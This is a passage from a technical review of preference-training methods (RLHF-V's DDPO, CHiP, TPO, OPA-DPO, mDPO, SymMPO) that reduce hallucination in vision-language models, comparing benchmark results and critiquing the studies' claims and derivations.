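Yu and colleagues first tuned Muffin on VQAv2, the set of image questions with short human answers, and then trained it with DDPO on their 1,400 corrected responses. The resulting model, which they call RLHF-V after the method, had a lower hallucination rate than the original Muffin on every hallucination test they ran.

### RLHF-V compared with Muffin

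| Test | Muffin | RLHF-V | Relative fall | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level rate | 50.5% | 12.2% | 76% | 13.6% |
| Object HalBench, mention-level rate | 24.5% | 7.5% | 69% | 7.3% |
| MHumanEval, errors of any type | 74.7% | 55.5% | 26% | 45.9% |
| MHumanEval, objects | 33.6% | 21.9% | 35% | 22.6% |
| MHumanEval, positions | 16.4% | 7.5% | 54% | 12.3% |
| MHumanEval, numbers | 26.0% | 14.4% | 45% | 11.0% |
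| MMHal-Bench, marked by people | 68.8% | 52.1% | 24% | 31.3% |

Yu and colleagues say in their abstract that the method lowers Muffin's hallucination rate by 34.8%. That is the relative fall for object errors on MHumanEval, and the fall for errors of all types is 25.7%. Of 146 responses from each model, people found at least one error in 109 of Muffin's and 81 of RLHF-V's, so more than half of RLHF-V's responses still contained a hallucination.

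A response-level rate can understate an improvement, because a response that goes from four errors to one still counts as hallucinated. If errors were spread randomly across responses, with an average of $m$ per response, the share of responses with no error would be $e^{-m}$. A drop in the response-level hallucination rate from 74.7% to 55.5% would then mean $m$ fell from 1.37 to 0.81, or by 41%. Real errors cluster in long descriptions, so this is only a rough guide.

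RLHF-V hallucinated objects about as often as GPT-4V and positions less often, yet fewer of GPT-4V's responses contained any error. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how the errors were distributed. The worst 45.6% of GPT-4V's hallucinated responses contained three quarters of its errors, compared with the worst 64.6% for RLHF-V. GPT-4V's errors of different types tended to occur in the same responses, which left more responses without errors. GPT-4V also mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response as RLHF-V while hallucinating objects at a similar rate.

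The effect on helpfulness was mixed. The informativeness score GPT-4 assigned on MMHal-Bench rose from 33.4 to 40.0, and the conversation score on LLaVA-Bench rose from 89.3 to 93.1. But the LLaVA-Bench score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3, and the score for complex reasoning fell from 97.7 to 91.6. Yu and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't sacrifice helpfulness, which seems slightly overstated given these two declines.

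Another group, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), repeated the comparison in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, testing the published weights of RLHF-V against the original Muffin. RLHF-V had a lower response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench (8.5% against 53.0%) and on MMHal-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge (56.2% against 66.7%). It was also more accurate on AMBER's yes-or-no questions (82.0% against 74.2%). The difference between the two models is therefore real and fairly large, but this comparison can't show how much of it is due to the corrections, because RLHF-V also had VQAv2 tuning that the original Muffin lacked.

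### How much of the gain came from the corrections

Yu and colleagues also tested a model with only the VQAv2 tuning and one trained on the corrections with plain DPO instead of DDPO. The figures are response-level rates, and all but the last column come from MHumanEval.

| Training | Any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 68.8% |
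| VQAv2 tuning only | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 58.3% |
| VQAv2 and corrections, plain DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 54.2% |
| VQAv2 and corrections, DDPO | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 52.1% |

On MHumanEval, half of the improvement came before the model saw any corrections. Tuning on VQAv2 reduced the number of responses with an error from 109 to 95. Training on the corrections with plain DPO reduced it further to 84, and using DDPO instead, which gives extra weight to the corrected words, reduced it to 81.

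The two kinds of data helped with different errors. VQAv2 tuning did not reduce object or position errors, so all of the improvement there came from the corrections. Most of the improvement in number errors came from VQAv2 tuning, which removed them from 13 responses. Training on the corrections with DDPO removed them from only 4 more. This may be because VQAv2 contains many counting questions.

VQAv2 tuning and the human corrections helped with different tasks. If the human labels for the MMHal-Bench questions were the same in both tests, subtracting the MMHal-Bench results from the MHumanEval results gives the results for MHumanEval's 50 detailed descriptions. By that calculation, Muffin made an error in 43 of the descriptions, the VQAv2-tuned model in 39, the plain DPO model in 32 and RLHF-V in 31. VQAv2 tuning would then explain 10 of the 16 improved answers to the MMHal-Bench questions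 but only 4 of the 12 improved descriptions. That makes sense, since VQAv2 consists of questions, and Yu and colleagues collected many of their corrections on descriptions.

These comparisons use a small number of responses. Training on the corrections with DDPO lowered the overall rate by 9.6 points beyond VQAv2 tuning. Treating the two sets of responses as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 21 points. Both models responded to the same prompts, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise, but it would need the label of each response. The gap of three responses between DDPO and plain DPO could easily be due to chance. DDPO had position errors in six fewer responses than plain DPO, but number errors in four more.

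Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *CHiP* that the corrections helped. They trained the VQAv2-tuned Muffin with plain DPO on the published version of the corrections, about 5,000 pairs. On the 300 images of Object HalBench, the response-level hallucination rate fell from 21.5% to 13.1%. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same experiment suggests that the corrections account for only part of RLHF-V's best result. Yu and colleagues reported that the hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, but if the VQAv2-tuned model was already at 21.5%, about three quarters of that fall was not due to the corrections. The figures come from different groups, but Liu and colleagues measured a similar rate of 53.0% for the original Muffin, which suggests that the 50.5% starting point was not unusual.

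VQAv2 tuning more than halved the rate of invented objects on Object HalBench but left object errors on MHumanEval unchanged. The images may partly explain the difference. VQAv2 and Object HalBench both use COCO photographs, and Object HalBench checks only COCO's 80 object categories, so the tuning may have taught Muffin about the objects that the benchmark covers. About two thirds of MHumanEval's images come from another collection, and its annotators could mark any object.

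Yu and colleagues did not report a control model trained only to imitate the corrected responses, without the original responses as a contrast. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement depends on showing the model its own errors, which they give as the main reason the method works.

### Two hundred corrections against 2,200 rankings

Yu and colleagues also trained models on parts of their data. The hallucination rate on MHumanEval and the number of wrong segments both fell quickly as they added corrections. A model trained on just 200 corrected responses had about the same hallucination rate as one trained on 2,200 human rankings from the LLaVA-RLHF dataset. They attribute this to clearer labels and to feedback on the specific words that were wrong.

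However, the two datasets differ in more than the type of feedback. The corrections are edits of Muffin's own responses, while the ranked responses came from a different model, a version of LLaVA that Sun and colleagues had instruction-tuned. They generated its responses at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model sometimes choose less likely words, so that the answers would vary.

That model has a different image encoder from Muffin's and a newer version of the language model, so it may make different mistakes. A ranking might teach Muffin to avoid an error it rarely makes, whereas each correction concerns an error it did make. The rankings also compare versions of the last answer in a conversation, while many of the corrections are about detailed descriptions, which make up a third of MHumanEval. The experiment can't separate the effect of finer feedback from that of using Muffin's own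 errors on tasks closer to those in the benchmark.

A fairer test would have people rank pairs of Muffin's responses to the same prompts that the annotators corrected. Until someone does this, the result supports the weaker claim that 200 corrections of a model's own responses can be as useful for training it as 2,200 rankings of another model's responses.

Counting responses also overstates the gap in human effort. With an average of 2.65 corrected segments per response, 200 responses contain about 530 corrections, and each requires someone to find an error and work out what the picture shows. Sun and colleagues paid 30 cents per ranking, so 2,200 rankings would cost $660. Correcting 200 responses would be cheaper only if each response cost less than $3.30 to correct.

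Yu and colleagues also compare the finished models. RLHF-V, trained with 1,400 corrected responses, had a hallucination rate of 55.5% on MHumanEval, compared with 72.6% for LLaVA-RLHF, trained with 10,000 rankings. This comparison is even weaker evidence about the effect of feedback type, because the models also differ in their image encoders, instruction data and training algorithms.

### Whether more corrections would help

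Hallucination rates fell steeply in Yu and colleagues' results, so they expected more feedback to bring further gains. Later results with Muffin show little sign of this. When Fu and colleagues applied plain DPO to about 5,000 pairs, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 13.1%, no better than the 12.2% RLHF-V had reached with 1,400. The comparison isn't clean, since Fu and colleagues went through the data three times instead of seven and used a different loss. Still, a large benefit from more than three times as many corrections would probably have been visible.

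*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) covers scaling more fully, although its preference pairs were generated automatically rather than by people. The base model was LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Preference pairs | Response-level rate, Object HalBench | Response-level rate, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 38.6% | 23.2% | 48.3% |
| 1,300 | 28.8% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| 2,600 | 22.6% | 16.1% | 44.4% |
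| 5,200 | 12.2% | 12.6% | 40.8% |
| 8,100 | 10.4% | 11.0% | 38.7% |

Increasing the number of pairs from 600 to 5,200 lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 26 points, and adding another 2,900 lowered it by less than 2. Meanwhile, the model mentioned fewer and fewer of the objects that were in the pictures. The researchers recommend stopping at about 5,200 pairs. Human corrections might scale differently, but a falling hallucination rate alone wouldn't show that more corrections were worth paying for.

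### Results from marked errors

Gunjal and colleagues tested what a model could learn from 16,000 descriptions with marked errors but no corrections. They had InstructBLIP describe 50 COCO images that were not in their dataset, then labelled the descriptions by the same rules as the training data. They measured the share of words in inaccurate segments, leaving out subjective analysis. They chose this measure because they didn't want to reward a model for avoiding hallucinations by saying nothing.

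| Method | Inaccurate words | Change from InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 29% | |
| FDPO, most likely words | 17% | 41% lower |
| FDPO, random sampling | 25% | 14% lower |
| Best of 16 responses | 18% | 38% lower |
| Best of 64 responses | 13% | 55% lower |
| Worst of 64 responses | 47% | 62% higher |

The 41% reduction applies when the model always chooses the most likely next word. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, the reduction falls to 14%. That figure probably understates the benefit, because the baseline, InstructBLIP, always chose the most likely word and would presumably make more errors with random sampling too.

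Best-of-64 selection did better than FDPO, but going from 16 candidates to 64 took four times the work and lowered the share of inaccurate words by only 5 percentage points. The most striking result is the gap between the best and worst of the 64, which shows that the same model can describe the same image mostly correctly or get nearly half of it wrong. The reward model's scores separate the two fairly well.

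These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 50 images. The large number of words in the descriptions doesn't help much, since a model that misreads a picture may get several phrases wrong at once. Gunjal and colleagues also noticed that descriptions became slightly more generic after training, and perhaps less precise. Their measure would not detect this, because the score improves whether a mistaken "a red truck" is replaced with the vague "a vehicle" or the correct "a blue van".

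FDPO's 41% reduction and RLHF-V's 25.7% reduction are not evidence that marking errors works better than correcting them. The 41% is a fall in the share of wrong words, while the 25.7% is a fall in the share of responses with any error, which usually changes more slowly. The base models and test images were also different, and none of these studies trained the same model on marked and corrected versions of the same responses.

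### Imitating a stronger model

GPT-4V made fewer errors than RLHF-V and described more, so Yu and colleagues tried training RLHF-V to imitate it. They collected 1,200 long image descriptions from GPT-4V and used them as ordinary instruction data. RLHF-V's responses then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before, but the hallucination rate on MHumanEval rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above the original Muffin's rate. The rate for object errors rose from 21.9% to 45.2%, and the overall rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 52.1% to 62.5%.

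The paper attributes this to training text that described more than the model could see. GPT-4V processed images at a much higher resolution and had a stronger language model. If GPT-4V mentions a small clock on a far wall and RLHF-V can't make out the clock, RLHF-V learns to mention clocks in that kind of room whether or not it sees one. Corrections avoid much of this problem because they keep most of what the model wrote.

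Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because longer responses have more room for errors. Suppose that every object mention is equally likely to be wrong and that errors are independent. With 1.8 times as many mentions, the object error rate would then rise from 21.9% to

$$1-(1-0.219)^{1.8}\approx 36\%.$$

The actual rate was 45.2%, so by this rough calculation, extra length explains about three fifths of the increase. The rest is consistent with the model describing things beyond its ability. The model could also have learned some errors directly from GPT-4V, which hallucinated in 45.9% of its own responses on MHumanEval.

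### Later work with the same corrections

Yu and colleagues also trained LLaVA on their data, but the effect was much smaller than on Muffin. Later researchers used the published corrections to test new training methods on other models.

Fu and colleagues' method, CHiP, adds three terms to plain DPO. The first gives extra weight to the changed words, much as DDPO does. The second limits how far the model's predictions move at each token. The third compares images instead of responses, training the model to assign the corrected response a higher probability given the original photograph than given a noisy copy.

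*Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the pairs but not the annotators' record of which words they changed. Its method, TPO, adds noise to the image and measures how much the model's score for each word changes. The score for "grey" should change more than the score for "a", because the colour depends on the picture. Training then encourages word choices that depend more on the image.

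The table gives response-level hallucination rates. GPT-4 judged the MMHal-Bench responses.

| Base model | Test | Before | Plain DPO | DDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin-13B, VQAv2-tuned | Object HalBench | 21.5% | 13.1% | not tested | 6.2% (CHiP) |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Object HalBench | 14.1% | 11.0% | not tested | 4.9% (CHiP) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHal-Bench | 61.5% | 58.3% | 60.4% | 51.0% (TPO) |
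| LLaVA-1.5-13B | MMHal-Bench | 53.1% | 51.0% | 52.1% | 45.8% (TPO) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MMHal-Bench | 29.0% | 28.1% | not tested | 18.8% (TPO) |

Plain DPO on these corrections lowered the rate for every model in the table, though not by much for the newer ones. On MMHal-Bench, it raised LLaVA-1.6's rate from 42.7% to 43.8%, a difference of one response. The benefit for that model is clearer on AMBER, where its rate fell from 48.6% to 38.9% over about 1,000 descriptions.

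DDPO did not outperform plain DPO on MMHal-Bench for either size of LLaVA-1.5. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, plain DPO raised the smaller model's accuracy from 71.7% to 77.5%, and DDPO raised it to 74.8%. The larger model's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 83.2% with plain DPO and 79.2% with DDPO. DDPO did better with the smaller model on HallusionBench, a set of questions that includes optical illusions and edited images. Plain DPO lowered that model's accuracy from 47.2% to 43.8%, while DDPO raised it to 48.3%. Gu and colleagues ran DDPO as a competitor to their own method and may not have found its best settings. Still, their results and the three-response difference in the original experiment give little reason to think that DDPO is generally better.

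Extra weight on the changed words may still help when it supplements plain DPO instead of replacing it. On LLaVA-1.6, removing this weighting from CHiP raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 4.9% to 8.6%, and removing the image comparison raised it to 9.2%. When the comparison used a randomly chosen photograph instead of a noisy copy of the original, the rate was 10.9%, about the same as with plain DPO. Presumably the model can tell an unrelated picture from the original without looking at the details.

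CHiP's advantage was less obvious to people. Experts who compared its responses with those of plain DPO on MMHal-Bench rated the two equally good in 63.5% of cases. Fu and colleagues also tried training LLaVA-1.6's image encoder, which they normally left unchanged. With plain DPO, this lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench only from 11.0% to 10.1%, so most of the improvement didn't require changing the encoder.

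Qwen2-VL, the strongest base model in the table, gained almost nothing from plain DPO. It hallucinated in about one fewer of the 96 responses on MMHal-Bench, and its accuracy on AMBER stayed at 86.5%. It may no longer make many of the corrected errors. TPO did much better on MMHal-Bench, with about ten fewer hallucinated responses, which suggests that the pairs were still useful for this model. But accuracy on AMBER with TPO was 86.4%, so the improvement appeared on a small test judged by GPT-4 and not on a much larger one with fixed answers.

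## Why a model can fail to learn from a correction

A model that no longer makes the corrected errors, as may be true of Qwen2-VL, has little to learn from the corrections. Researchers have proposed two other reasons for failure that could affect any model. The corrected text may be something the model would hardly ever write itself, or the model may learn which wording people prefer without learning to check the image.

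### Corrections the model would not have written

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO depends heavily on its data being on-policy. They call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold. A response that someone else has rewritten may fall below that threshold.

Yang and colleagues base their argument on the KL penalty. Each response $y$ contributes $\pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ to the KL divergence. If the reference model's probability for a response approaches zero while the trained model's stays above zero, this contribution grows without limit. They conclude that methods with this objective can "never" learn a preferred response that has a near-zero probability under the reference model.

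DPO has no separate KL term, so they also look at how the loss changes the model. The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(r_l-r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $r_w=\beta\,h(y_w)$ and $r_l=\beta\,h(y_l)$ are the rewards of the corrected and original responses. The update weight, $\sigma(r_l-r_w)$, shrinks from 0.5 as the corrected response becomes more likely relative to its starting point, however low that starting point was.

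Suppose the reference model gives the corrected response a probability of $10^{-20}$, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the probability of the original response doesn't change. When the update weight has halved to 0.25, the corrected response is about 59,000 times as likely as before, but its probability is still only $6\times10^{-16}$. When the weight reaches 0.1, the probability is about $3.5\times10^{-11}$. The pair now has only a fifth of its initial weight in training, but the model would still almost never write the corrected response.

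### Whether such text can never be learned

The word "never" is only right in the limit of zero probability, and a language model's probabilities are never exactly zero. If training raised the response in the example from $10^{-20}$ to 0.1, its contribution to the KL divergence would be

$$0.1\times\log\frac{0.1}{10^{-20}}\approx 4.4\text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This is large but finite, and slightly less than the 4.6 that it costs to raise "grey" from 1% to 100%. The update weight at that point would be about 0.012, a fortieth of its initial value. Learning would be slow, and training might well stop long before then, but nothing in the objective rules it out.

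The probability of a whole response is also a poor guide to whether the model could have written it. If a model gives each of 80 tokens a probability of 70%, the whole response has a probability of about $4\times10^{-13}$. Almost any long description looks off-policy by this measure, even one the model has just produced. Checking which words in the response were unlikely makes more sense.

A small edit leaves most words as likely as they were. Suppose the reference model gives "red" a probability of 60% and "grey" 1%, and training changes these to 10% and 50%. If nothing else in the responses changes, the margin with $\beta=0.1$ is 0.57 and the update weight is still 0.36. The model can learn to prefer "grey" well before the weight gets close to zero. A longer rewrite is harder to learn because the small probabilities multiply. Five new words with a probability of 1% each make a response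 $10^{10}$ times less likely than if the model were certain of them.

RLHF-V reduced hallucinations by training on human edits, without first making the model more likely to produce those edits. This is evidence against the strong claim that a model can't learn from corrections it is unlikely to produce, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that such corrections teach the model less than they could.

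### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

Yang and colleagues' remedy, On-Policy Alignment or OPA-DPO, changes the model before DPO starts so that the corrections are no longer unlikely. It has four steps:

1. The model writes responses to a set of images and prompts. Some randomness in the choice of words helps to reveal the errors it tends to make.
2. GPT-4V corrects the responses sentence by sentence. It sees the image and an approximate ideal answer, and its instructions are to change as little as possible.
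3. The model trains to imitate the corrected responses and the ideal answers, as in ordinary instruction tuning.
4. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model, which also serves as the new reference model.

In the second step, GPT-4V also rates each sentence from 1 to 4 and records whether an error comes from misreading the image or misusing language. It may add missing information if the answer needs it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V sometimes hallucinates, and their example of its feedback contains hallucinations.

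The ratings determine how much each sentence counts in the DPO loss. Yang and colleagues say they want to focus on the wrong sentences, as DDPO does with wrong words, but the weights they list are highest for accurate sentences and lowest for completely wrong ones. The mismatch probably matters little, because removing these weights, along with similar ones for image errors, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's response-level hallucination rate on AMBER only from 11.6% to 12.6%.

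They trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on 4,800 examples. The table gives response-level hallucination rates, with coverage measured on AMBER.

| Model and training | AMBER | Object HalBench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7% | 55.7% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 52.8% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 23.0% | 48.0% |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6% | 13.0% | 47.9% |
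| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8% | 51.0% | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 21.4% | 31.3% | 54.1% |
| Preference training only | 27.5% | 32.7% | 50.4% |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 12.8% | 16.3% | 48.3% |

OPA-DPO worked well with few examples, and skipping its fine-tuning step roughly doubled the hallucination rates. But preference training alone also reduced hallucinations on both tests, which suggests the model did learn from off-policy corrections.

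The results only partly support the explanation that fine-tuning makes the corrections learnable. For the smaller model, preference training lowered the AMBER rate by 12.1 points without fine-tuning and by 11.6 points after it, so the effects of the two steps seem to have added up. For the larger model, the reduction was 4.3 points without fine-tuning and 8.6 points after it, as Yang and colleagues' theory predicts.

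Yang and colleagues also measured how far the models moved by comparing their predictions for each token in 200 heavily revised responses. With the 7B model, preference training without fine-tuning produced an average KL divergence of 0.039 from the original model. They present this small value as evidence that the penalty held the model back. However, preference training succeeded after fine-tuning, even though it moved the model less, by 0.025 from its new reference model. Most of the movement came from the fine-tuning itself (0.276), which used a learning rate 20 times higher. That could account for much of the difference.

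HSA-DPO trains LLaVA-1.5-13B on corrections written by AI models without first fine-tuning on them, and its results also cast doubt on the need for that step. Yang and colleagues list its hallucination rate on AMBER as 13.4%, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%. However, HSA-DPO used 8,000 examples and did worse on MMHal-Bench (48% against 39%). Fine-tuning first may therefore help a model learn from corrections more efficiently without being essential.

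### The claim that dominant errors stay dominant

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind RLHF-V, argue that if a model's most likely next word is a hallucination, it remains the most likely after off-policy training. They offer a proof that the gap between the hallucinated word and any correct alternative never shrinks, unless that alternative is the word in the training example.

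That exception covers the word that a correction supplies. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to "red", 30% to "blue" and 10% to "grey", and the training example contains "grey". The proof covers only "red" and "blue", so it doesn't rule out "grey" overtaking both.

The proof also appears to have a sign error in its last step. In this example, one small training step of the kind analysed in the proof changes "red" to 58.5%, "blue" to 30.2% and "grey" to 11.3%, so the gap between "red" and "blue" shrinks. "Red" stays ahead of "blue" if the steps are small, but that is a much weaker result than the one claimed. The analysis also covers only imitation training of the model's last layer, not DPO, which directly lowers the probability of the wrong word whoever wrote the correction.

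Yu, Xu and colleagues wanted pairs in which the model had written both responses and the better one had no hallucinations. To find them, they trained a classifier based on Qwen2-VL-7B to judge whole responses. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only language model, labelled 8,400 training responses without seeing the images, by comparing each response with a reference answer and a list of objects in the image. The classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of the responses held back for testing, but this figure doesn't measure how well either model agrees with people.

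Their training had two rounds. In the first, the preferred response was an off-policy reference answer from an existing dataset. In the second, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the classifier picked the one least likely to contain a hallucination as the preferred response and the one most likely to contain one as the rejected response. If all five seemed accurate or all five seemed wrong, the researchers dropped the prompt. They used 6,400 prompts in total, many from the RLHF-V data, and gave more weight to pairs that the model distinguished poorly.

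For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 55.0% to 48.7% after the first round and to 12.3% after the second. On MMHal-Bench, it fell from 61% to 50% and then to 30%. To test whether on-policy data mattered, the researchers repeated the second round with reference answers as the preferred responses. They left out the extra weighting in both versions.

| Preferred responses in the second round | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
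|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 13.7% | 34% |
| Reference answers | 24.3% | 48% |

On-policy data clearly worked better here, but the reference answers still cut the hallucination rate on Object HalBench to half its level after the first round. The reference answers were complete answers from another source, which can differ from the model's responses in style, length and choice of detail. A correction of two or three words falls between the two kinds of data, and this experiment doesn't show which it resembles more.

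Choosing among a model's own responses can't fix an error the model makes every time. If the model misreads the coat in all five attempts, there is no accurate response to choose, and the method drops the prompt, even though a person could correct the error in a few words.

### When the corrected response becomes less likely too

DPO often lowers the probability of both the better response and the worse one. Fodeh and colleagues added their extra term to prevent this. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the problem likelihood displacement and show that it can occur even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small text model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

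The lost probability shifts to other words, which does little harm if they mean the same as the preferred one. But Razin and colleagues found that when the two answers had similar meanings, the words that gained most were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one. By analogy, training a model to prefer "grey" to "red" might make "blue" more likely instead, although the finding comes from three text models and may not carry over unchanged to image descriptions.

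Their theory predicts a greater risk when the model represents the two responses similarly. They add up the internal vectors that the model produces while reading each response, giving $H_w$ for the better one and $H_l$ for the worse one, and compute

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

A higher score means more similar responses. In Razin and colleagues' datasets, this score identified the harmful pairs, whereas measures based on the words alone did not. Minimal corrections may therefore not be the worst case, even though the two versions share nearly all their words. The score would be worth computing for human corrections before training on them. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also links the problem to similar responses, and reports that the preferred responses become less likely on test data as well as on the training pairs.

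Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, observed the same decline in vision-language models. Their solution is an additional loss, called an anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w)-\delta\big).$$

With $\delta=0$, their usual setting, this term falls only if the better response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, so the model can no longer improve by making both responses less likely at different speeds. OPA-DPO uses the same anchor. When Yang and colleagues removed it from the 7B model's training, the share of AMBER descriptions in which the model got stuck repeating itself rose from 0.6% to 6.7%.

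### Learning the wording without the image

A model can reduce the DPO loss without using the image if the text alone reveals which response is better. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this by training Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. The model trained without images did about the same or slightly better on MMHal-Bench. They call this unconditional preference because the model's preference doesn't depend on the image.

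The result is striking, but normal DPO had improved Bunny very little. Bunny's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 58% to 56%, or by about two of the 96 responses, so there was little improvement for the images to explain. The pairs also came from Silkie, a dataset of responses by 12 models. These responses differ in style and length, and a model can learn to prefer a style without seeing any images.

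Corrections offer fewer clues of this kind. For example, nothing in the phrase "a woman in a red coat" indicates that the coat in the image is grey. Deletions are more likely to teach the model a shortcut. If annotators often remove people from descriptions of street scenes, a model could learn to mention fewer people in those scenes without checking whether the image shows any. It would then hallucinate less on average but also leave out people who are in the image.

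To make the image matter, Wang, Zhou and colleagues add image-based pairs like those in CHiP. The response stays the same, the better image $m_w$ is the original, and the worse image $m_l$ is a random crop of less than 20% of it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,x)}\right).$$

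Here $x$ is only the text of the prompt. If the crop shows just the pond, the model should assign a higher probability to "a woman in a grey coat" given the full photograph than given the crop. Favoring certain words can't reduce this loss, because the words are the same for both images.

mDPO combines this loss with standard DPO and the anchor. The hallucination rates below are response-level.

| Model | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench | AMBER | Coverage on AMBER |
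|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | 58% | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| with DPO | 56% | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| with mDPO | 42% | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57% | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 65% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 54% | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

The method did much better than DPO on the same data, and experts who compared the two versions of Bunny on MMHal-Bench preferred the DPO version's response in only 11% of cases. Part of Bunny's improvement may come from giving less complete responses, since its coverage fell by 8 points. LLaVA's coverage stayed slightly above its original level, so its lower hallucination rate is better evidence that the method helped.

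OPA-DPO includes a similar image loss, but uses an image with 30% of its pixels masked instead of a cropped one. Without this loss, the 7B model's hallucination rate on AMBER rose from 11.6% to 15.4%, and 15.7% of its descriptions got stuck in repetition. Coverage also rose, from 47.9% to 50.7%. The image loss evidently affects how descriptions end, as well as improving the model's use of the picture.

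### Comparing two similar photographs

Liu and colleagues raise two objections to image-based pairs. One is mathematical. The term $\beta\log Z$, which cancels in ordinary DPO, doesn't cancel when the images differ, and this difference remains:

$$c=\beta\log Z(m_w,x)-\beta\log Z(m_l,x).$$

Earlier methods leave out the term $c$. If $u$ is the difference inside the sigmoid in mDPO's image loss, the update weight should be $\sigma(-(u+c))$, but these methods use $\sigma(-u)$. With $c=1$, for example, the weight at the start of training should be 0.27 instead of 0.5. This is a gap in the derivation, but $c$ doesn't depend on the trained model's parameters, so leaving it out changes only how strongly each pair counts. The model still learns to assign the response a higher probability with the right picture.

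Another objection in the SymMPO paper is that the image loss never compares a right answer with a wrong one for the same picture. SymMPO makes this comparison using pairs of similar photographs. For each image $m$, a program finds the most similar image $m'$ in the dataset, and each gets its own accurate response, $y$ and $y'$. The model should prefer $y$ to $y'$ for $m$, and $y'$ to $y$ for $m'$. For example, if one photograph shows a woman in a grey coat and the other a woman in a red coat, each description is right for its own photograph and wrong for the other.

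Under this design, a preference based only on wording cannot reduce the loss. Suppose the model ignored the images and gave $y$ a reward $d$ higher than $y'$ in both cases. The combined loss would be $-\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)$, which is never less than $2\log 2\approx1.39$, its value before training. Only a preference that changes with the image can bring the loss below that value. The partition-function terms in DPO also cancel, because each comparison uses the same image for both responses.

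SymMPO adds a penalty if the model's preference is much stronger for one image than for the other, and it keeps standard DPO and the anchor. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same 21,400 image-prompt pairs. They used AI-generated responses instead of human corrections. An AI model described each image, and DeepSeek-V3 sorted the claims in LLaVA's responses by whether they fitted the description. DeepSeek-V3 then used the sorted claims to write a good and a bad response.

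| Training | Object HalBench, response-level rate | MMHal-Bench, response-level rate | AMBER yes-or-no questions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 56.2% | 71.8% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% |

DPO greatly reduced wrong objects in descriptions but did not improve accuracy on AMBER's questions. This fits the idea that a model can learn to write safer descriptions without getting better at checking what is in the picture. Both methods with an image-based loss improved accuracy by about 9 to 11 points but did worse than DPO on descriptions.

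Liu and colleagues suspect that the AI-written image descriptions missed fine details and made the preference pairs noisy. That explanation is incomplete, because DPO used the same response pairs and still did best on Object HalBench. DPO may have taught the model to mention fewer objects, but this comparison doesn't include coverage.

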